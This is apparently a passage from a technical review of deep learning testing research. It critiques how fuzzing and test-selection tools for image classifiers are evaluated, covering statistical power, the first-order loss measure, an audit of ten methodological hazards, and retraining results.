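Mzoughi and colleagues compared the tools on ten groups of seeds and report significant differences, with large effects in most cases. They tested for significance with the Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the results instead of their sizes, and measured the differences with the Vargha-Delaney effect size. This is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one tool beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means that neither tool tends to do better. If tool A scores 70, 72 and 75 and tool B scores 68, 71 and 73, A wins six of the nine pairings,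 and the effect size is 0.67.

The number of runs limits what a statistical test can show. With five runs per tool, the paired Wilcoxon test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, even if one tool wins every time, so it can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten runs, the p-value can go as low as 0.002.

Ghamizi and colleagues list ten hazards for experiments on deep learning testing. They warn about outdated networks, weak attacks, unsuitable measures and test data that leak into training, but not about a lack of repeated runs. More runs would not fix any of the problems they describe. For example, if an experimenter sets FGSM's ε too low, the result will be misleading however many times the experiment is repeated.

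Their own experiments also involve less randomness than fuzzing, because they compute neuron coverage and other measures for trained networks on fixed sets of images. The same network always gives the same coverage for the same images, so repeating the calculation adds information only if it uses a different sample of images.

Chance effects accumulate during a fuzzing run because an image that enters the pool early can have hundreds of descendants. Results also depend on which seeds are drawn. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a single LeNet-4 seed produced all the failures that DLFuzz's default rule found, and without that seed the total might have been close to zero. Running the tool again on the same 20 seeds would not have revealed this, but running it on new groups of seeds, as Mzoughi and colleagues did, probably would have.

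Dan and colleagues fix the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, so that others can reproduce their runs exactly. But a fixed seed still gives only one of the possible results. *FuzzInsight* reports no repeated runs, so its 0.72-point difference on SVHN could be due to chance, though its 58-point average gap between DeepHunter's rule and TensorFuzz's almost certainly isn't.

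A comparison needs more runs when the difference between tools is small relative to the variation between runs. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is $n \approx 16\,s^2/d^2$ runs per tool, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ is the difference the experimenter wants to detect. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, detecting a half-point difference takes about 64 runs per tool. For a ten-point difference, the formula gives less than one run, so it is enough to do the few runs needed to measure the variation.

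## Judging tools by the models they help to improve

Error counts and coverage both score a tool by the images it makes. Some researchers would instead retrain the network on those images and score the tool by how much the network improves. Wang and colleagues, who developed RobOT, argue that finding a failure in a neural network isn't useful in the same way as finding a bug in ordinary software, which a programmer can then fix. Developers repair a network by retraining it, and retraining on some failures helps much more than retraining on others.

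### First-order loss

Adversarial training works best with images that raise the loss as far as possible within ε of the seed. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted to measure how close a test image comes to that maximum. The loss alone can't show this, because some seeds reach a high loss more easily than others. Their measure, first-order loss (FOL), estimates how much further the loss could still rise:

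$$FOL(x^t) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \langle x - x^t, g \rangle$$

Here $x^t$ is the test image, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all images within ε of the seed $x_0$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^t$. The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. If ε limits each pixel separately, the maximum is

$$FOL(x^t) = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \langle x^t - x_0, g \rangle$$

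Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 0.1 and the gradient is (3, −1). At the seed, FOL is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. An FGSM step changes the pixels by +0.1 and −0.1. If the gradient stays the same, FOL falls to 0.4 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0, because the loss can't rise any further within the limit. A low FOL therefore indicates a strong adversarial example.

Many testing tools limit the overall (Euclidean) distance from the seed instead, and for these the paper gives a simpler formula, $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$. Its proof assumes that the image can still move by ε from its current position, but the limit applies to the distance from the seed. In the example, the simpler formula gives about 0.32 wherever the image is, even where the loss can't rise any further. This version measures only how steep the loss is, and the loss can also be flat where a network is confidently right, so a low value doesn't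 always indicate a strong attack.

### RobOT's selection and retraining

RobOT has two rules for choosing retraining images from a large collection. The first divides the range of FOL values into equal sections and draws the same number of images at random from each. The second takes half of its images from the low end of the range and half from the high end, which mixes strong and weak adversarial examples.

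Wang and colleagues compared these rules with DeepGini, which prefers images on which the network is undecided. If $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, the DeepGini score is

$$Gini(x) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18.

RobOT can also generate its own images, using DLFuzz's search objective with FOL in place of the hidden neurons' outputs. It saves a misclassified image if FOL has reached a new high or dropped almost to zero. RobOT then adds the saved images to the training data, retrains the network and measures its accuracy on a separate set of attacked images. It repeats the process until the accuracy meets the user's target or the budget runs out.

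The experiments used LeNet-5 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on 10,000 FGSM images and 10,000 PGD images per dataset. They gave RobOT's fuzzer and ADAPT the same running time, then retrained the networks on each tool's images. The table gives averages over the four datasets:

| Running time | Errors found, RobOT | Errors found, ADAPT | Robustness gain, RobOT | Robustness gain, ADAPT |
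|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,313 | 4,480 | 29.3% | 16.0% |
| 10 minutes | 6,712 | 9,026 | 38.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 minutes | 13,667 | 17,864 | 51.1% | 34.2% |

ADAPT found about 30% more errors than RobOT at every stopping point, but its images improved the networks less. Anyone who wanted a more robust network would have chosen the wrong tool by comparing error counts. The size of RobOT's lead depends heavily on Fashion-MNIST, where the gain after 20 minutes was 69.0% with RobOT and 27.2% with ADAPT. On the other three datasets, RobOT led by an average of about nine percentage points.

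When used to select images, the FOL rules improved robustness by 30% to 85% more than DeepGini did, depending on whether the images came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz, ADAPT, or a combination of FGSM and PGD. Among the three testing tools, ADAPT's images raised robustness most (53.4% on average), followed by DeepXplore's (48.4%) and DLFuzz's (31.2%). On every dataset except CIFAR-10, the FGSM and PGD images often raised robustness more than those from any of the three tools.

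The robustness score favours FOL because it is accuracy under FGSM and PGD, which raise the loss, and FOL measures how far an image has raised the loss. When Wang and colleagues retrained networks on attack images and tested them on images from the three testing tools, robustness was 19 to 26 points lower. They didn't run DeepHunter, use an attack stronger than PGD, or include ordinary adversarial training as a baseline.

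### Ten hazards in thirty papers

In September 2023, Ghamizi and colleagues examined how common such gaps are. They collected 86 papers from 2018 to 2022 and audited the 30 that had appeared at leading software-engineering venues. Twenty-one of those 30 did not try to improve a model.

The audit covered ten hazards. Many don't apply to every paper, so the last column also gives how many papers each hazard applied to, calculated from the audit's counts.

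| Hazard | Why it matters | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outdated models | Older networks may be easier to break and to improve | 7 of 30 |
| 2. Only undefended models | Attacks succeed more often, and repairs look larger | 22 of 24 |
| 3. No data augmentation in training | The gain may come from having more varied data | 12 of 14 |
| 4. Untuned settings | A badly trained network has more errors to find | 12 of 14 |
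| 5. Unsuitable metrics | Near-copies can inflate an error count | 16 of 30 |
| 6. Data leakage | The same seeds supply the retraining and evaluation images | 7 of 9 |
| 7. Weak evaluation | Weak attacks make a network look robust | 30 of 30 |
| 8. No control for extra training | More epochs on the old data may help just as much | 7 of 9 |
| 9. No augmentation in retraining | Ordinary rotations or crops may help just as much | 6 of 9 |
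| 10. No adversarial training | The standard defence may work better | 8 of 8 |

The counts for hazards 3 and 4 include papers that didn't say what they had done. For hazard 2, Ghamizi and colleagues write that 22 papers evaluated robustness improvements only on undefended models, but they count only four or five papers that set out to improve robustness. The 22 probably include every paper that used only undefended models, whatever its aim.

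Whether hazard 5 is a fault depends partly on the purpose of testing. Ghamizi and colleagues define testing as revealing or creating errors that developers could use to improve the model. By that definition, a count of errors can't be enough to judge a testing tool.

### Surprise adequacy and the six networks

Ghamizi and colleagues ran experiments on six CIFAR-10 networks to show that the hazards affect results. One was the undefended network described earlier, and the other five were robust networks from published research, which the paper names after their lead authors: Engstrom, Carmon, Rebuffi and Gowal (two networks). The experiments tested neuron coverage, DeepGini, FOL and two forms of surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual the network's response to an input is compared with its responses to the training data.

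Both forms use the outputs $a(x)$ of a layer near the end of the network. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training inputs $T$ cluster around $x$. In the version that *FuzzInsight* gives, with $K$ as a bell-shaped weighting function, it is

$$LSA(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i \in T} K\big(a(x) - a(x_i)\big)\right)$$

A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses the nearest training input that the network assigns to the same class as $x$. It divides the distance from $x$ to that input by the distance from that input to the nearest training input of any other class. Distances of 2 and 4 give a DSA of 0.5. If the first distance grows to 6, DSA rises to 1.5.

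Ghamizi and colleagues first tested whether the measures can find misclassified images. They split 1,000 images at random into 40 groups and correlated each group's score with the network's accuracy on that group. A useful measure should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, because it should give the highest scores to the groups with the most errors. They ran this test on ordinary images, AutoAttack images and images with common corruptions.

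DSA did well on ordinary and AutoAttack images, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.96. Neuron coverage had correlations of 0.79 to 0.93 on the robust networks' AutoAttack images, so groups with higher coverage contained fewer errors. Changing a single setting reversed the sign of some correlations. For the smaller Gowal network under AutoAttack, the correlation for neuron coverage was −0.69 at t = 0.25 and 0.79 at t = 0.5. For Rebuffi's network on ordinary images, the correlation for LSA changed from 0.91 to −0.84 when the number of features rose from 100 to 300.

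The paper's conclusion that none of the measures correlates with accuracy on corrupted images is nearly right. With 40 groups, a correlation beyond about ±0.31 is statistically significant at the 5% level, and three of the 24 values in the main table are beyond that threshold. The largest is 0.45, for neuron coverage on Engstrom's network.

### Repairing the undefended network

Ghamizi and colleagues fine-tuned each network for 40 more epochs on images that the measures had selected. In the adversarial version, they also trained on PGD images made from the selected ones. The table gives the undefended network's percentage accuracy after fine-tuning. AutoAugment is a standard set of colour and shape changes.

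| Adversarial fine-tuning with | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection measure | 86.5 | 68.9 | 85.0 | 36.6 |
| AutoAugment | 85.2 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 33.1 |
| Neuron coverage | 75.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 23.8 |
| DeepGini | 68.2 | 62.9 | 64.3 | 20.1 |
| LSA | 65.5 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 7.0 |
| FOL | 9.2 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.8 |

Under FGSM, selection by neuron coverage looks almost as good as plain adversarial fine-tuning, at 67.9% against 68.9%. Under AutoAttack, coverage made the repair clearly worse, at 23.8% against 36.6%, which testing only with FGSM would have missed.

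The PGD column looks wrong because, after plain fine-tuning, the network is more accurate under PGD (85.0%) than under FGSM (68.9%). The Sabre evaluation had the same warning sign. Either the PGD attack was faulty or the network had learned to resist that particular attack, so the AutoAttack figures are safer to rely on.

The FOL result is probably weak evidence about RobOT. Random guessing would also achieve about 9% accuracy with ten classes, so the training itself seems to have failed. The same happened with the larger Gowal network. On the other four networks, fine-tuning with FOL gave ordinary results.

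### Robust networks and the paper's general claims

Ghamizi and colleagues write that adversarial training always achieves the best improvement in robustness. Their results for the five robust networks are more mixed. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Network | Before fine-tuning | Plain adversarial fine-tuning | Best selection measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 49.3 | 54.2 | 47.2 (neuron coverage) |
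| Carmon | 59.5 | 57.8 | 52.6 (FOL) |
| Rebuffi | 66.6 | 54.5 | 50.6 (neuron coverage) |
| Gowal, larger | 66.1 | 64.8 | 66.2 (DeepGini) |
| Gowal, smaller | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.9 (LSA) |

Plain adversarial fine-tuning improved only Engstrom's network and made the other four less robust. On both Gowal networks, one selection measure did slightly better than plain fine-tuning. The differences are under two points on 1,000 images, so they may be due to chance. The table supports the narrower claim that no selection measure clearly improved a robust network.

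The paper also attributes the best results on corrupted images to extra training and ordinary augmentation, not to the measures. This holds for four of the six networks, but not for Rebuffi's network or the larger Gowal network. For Rebuffi's network, the best result overall was 76.9%, from adversarial fine-tuning with neuron coverage, compared with a best of 75.2% without a selection measure. For the larger Gowal network, the best result was 76.3% with DeepGini, compared with 76.0% without a selection measure.

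The experiment's split of the training data may have put the measures at a disadvantage. According to the paper, the networks repaired with a measure were trained on half of the original training set plus a selected 10% of the other half, while the plain baseline had the full set. Ghamizi and colleagues say that every network saw the same amount of different data, but they don't explain how that fits these proportions.

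### Reusing the seeds

The evidence on data leakage is much more consistent. When Ghamizi and colleagues evaluated networks on the same seeds that had supplied the retraining images, every accuracy they report went up. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, with separate seeds and with reused seeds:

| Network | Neuron coverage | DeepGini | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 23.8 → 27.3 | 20.1 → 26.6 | 7.0 → 8.3 |
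| Engstrom | 47.2 → 57.4 | 47.0 → 58.6 | 46.9 → 55.9 |
| Carmon | 50.4 → 62.7 | 51.0 → 67.8 | 44.7 → 54.7 |
| Gowal, smaller | 57.0 → 87.4 | 57.6 → 96.2 | 63.9 → 92.4 |

Carmon's network, the paper's own example, seemed to gain 12.3 points with neuron coverage. On the smaller Gowal network, reusing the seeds raised the DeepGini result by 38.6 points. Seven of the nine audited papers that retrained a model also reused their seeds, so leakage could account for most of their reported improvements.

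### What the audit didn't run

The experiments tested the tools' measures rather than the complete tools. Ghamizi and colleagues scored existing images by neuron coverage but didn't use DeepXplore or ADAPT to generate new ones. They took their measures from six methods, which did not include DeepHunter. The 23.8% figure is therefore not a result for any of these tools. Similarly, RobOT generates its own high-loss images, but the audit used FOL only to choose which images to train on.

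Ghamizi and colleagues also took neuron coverage and surprise adequacy from a separate software library, and adapted the gradient steps of the other methods from one machine-learning framework to another. This may have changed the results, and it might explain why two of the FOL runs collapsed. DSA, the best measure at finding misclassified images, is missing from the repair results.

### Retraining results from 2025 and 2026

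Recent papers report large gains from retraining, but some of the same problems remain. In *FuzzInsight*, retraining networks on fuzzed images raised their accuracy on other fuzzed images from 2.8% to 80.4%, averaged over four datasets. The initial accuracy was so low because the evaluation set was deliberately made up of failures found by fuzzing. Each network was retrained on failures found with one coverage criterion and tested on failures found with the others. But all the fuzzing runs used the same pool of test images and the same transformations, so one altered version of a traffic sign could be in the training data and another version of the same sign in the evaluation data.

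The study also uses the original test images to check that retraining hasn't harmed ordinary accuracy, and calls them an independent benchmark. But these images were the fuzzer's seeds, so the network had already trained on altered versions of many of them. This may be why accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test set rose by more than three points after retraining. The paper reports no comparison with random use of the same transformations, so it is unclear how much the fuzzer contributed.

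Its comparison of seed selection rules is more informative, because the leakage affects all of them. On CIFAR-100, retraining raised accuracy on fuzzed images by 84 points with Equalized Sampling, 77 with DeepHunter's rule and 24 with TensorFuzz's. Retraining with TensorFuzz's rule also lowered accuracy on the original test images by 43 points, apparently because the network overfitted to the few seeds that this rule uses.

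*DILLEMA* (2025) tested generated images as extra training data for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. After 90 epochs of training on both the original and generated images, accuracy rose by 52.27% on the generated tests and by 20.19% on the original ones. To know whether the generated images caused this gain, we would need the result of another 90 epochs of training without them.

In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), retraining on a prioritised set of adversarial images usually raised accuracy on a random 10% sample of each adversarial dataset, but sometimes lowered it. Prioritising by measures that use the network's internal outputs, including neuron boundary coverage, gave larger gains than prioritising by other measures. This is some evidence in favour of coverage, but only for images of the same kind as those used in retraining.

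### Finding failures without improving the model

There is a good case against judging tests by retraining, because a failure can be useful even if retraining on it achieves nothing. It may lead a company to delay a release, choose another model or keep a person in charge of difficult cases. An older definition describes testing as "any activity designed to reveal machine learning bugs". Ghamizi and colleagues reject it, arguing that networks always make some errors and that every error has many near-copies, so finding one more is worth little. That is a good argument against raw error counts, but it doesn't apply to a tool that finds a new kind of failure.

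A retraining score also depends on how the experimenter retrains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared 15 rules for choosing which inputs to label in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026). On a driving network that faced attacked images, retraining on 50 selected images alone improved performance by 7.4 points on average, while adding 50 to the original training data improved it by 26.8 points. For Android malware detectors, training on the selected apps alone usually worked better.

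Zhang and colleagues treat finding faults and guiding retraining as separate goals, and their results support this distinction. They selected 50 to 200 inputs at a time (125 on average) and tested the retrained models only on inputs they had not selected. The table gives averages over 22 classification settings with images, text and Android apps.

| Selection rule | Misclassified inputs | Fault clusters | Change in accuracy after retraining |
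|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105.1 | 10.2 | −0.28 points |
| k-multisection coverage | 13.5 | 2.1 | +4.37 points |

DSA found nearly eight times as many errors as k-multisection coverage and almost five times as many clusters, but k-multisection coverage was far better for retraining. It was the best of the 15 rules on these settings, but only slightly better than random selection. Across all 30 settings, which include driving, it improved performance by 4.29 points, compared with 4.04 for random selection.

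DSA's average gain is low mainly because of the malware detectors. Without them, DSA would have gained an average of 3.6 points and k-multisection coverage 5.2 points. In one setting, the detector misclassified every app that DSA selected, which is the best possible result for finding its errors, but retraining on those apps lowered its accuracy by 27.9 points. If Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the selected apps alone, as their earlier comparison favoured, it had misclassified every app in its retraining data.
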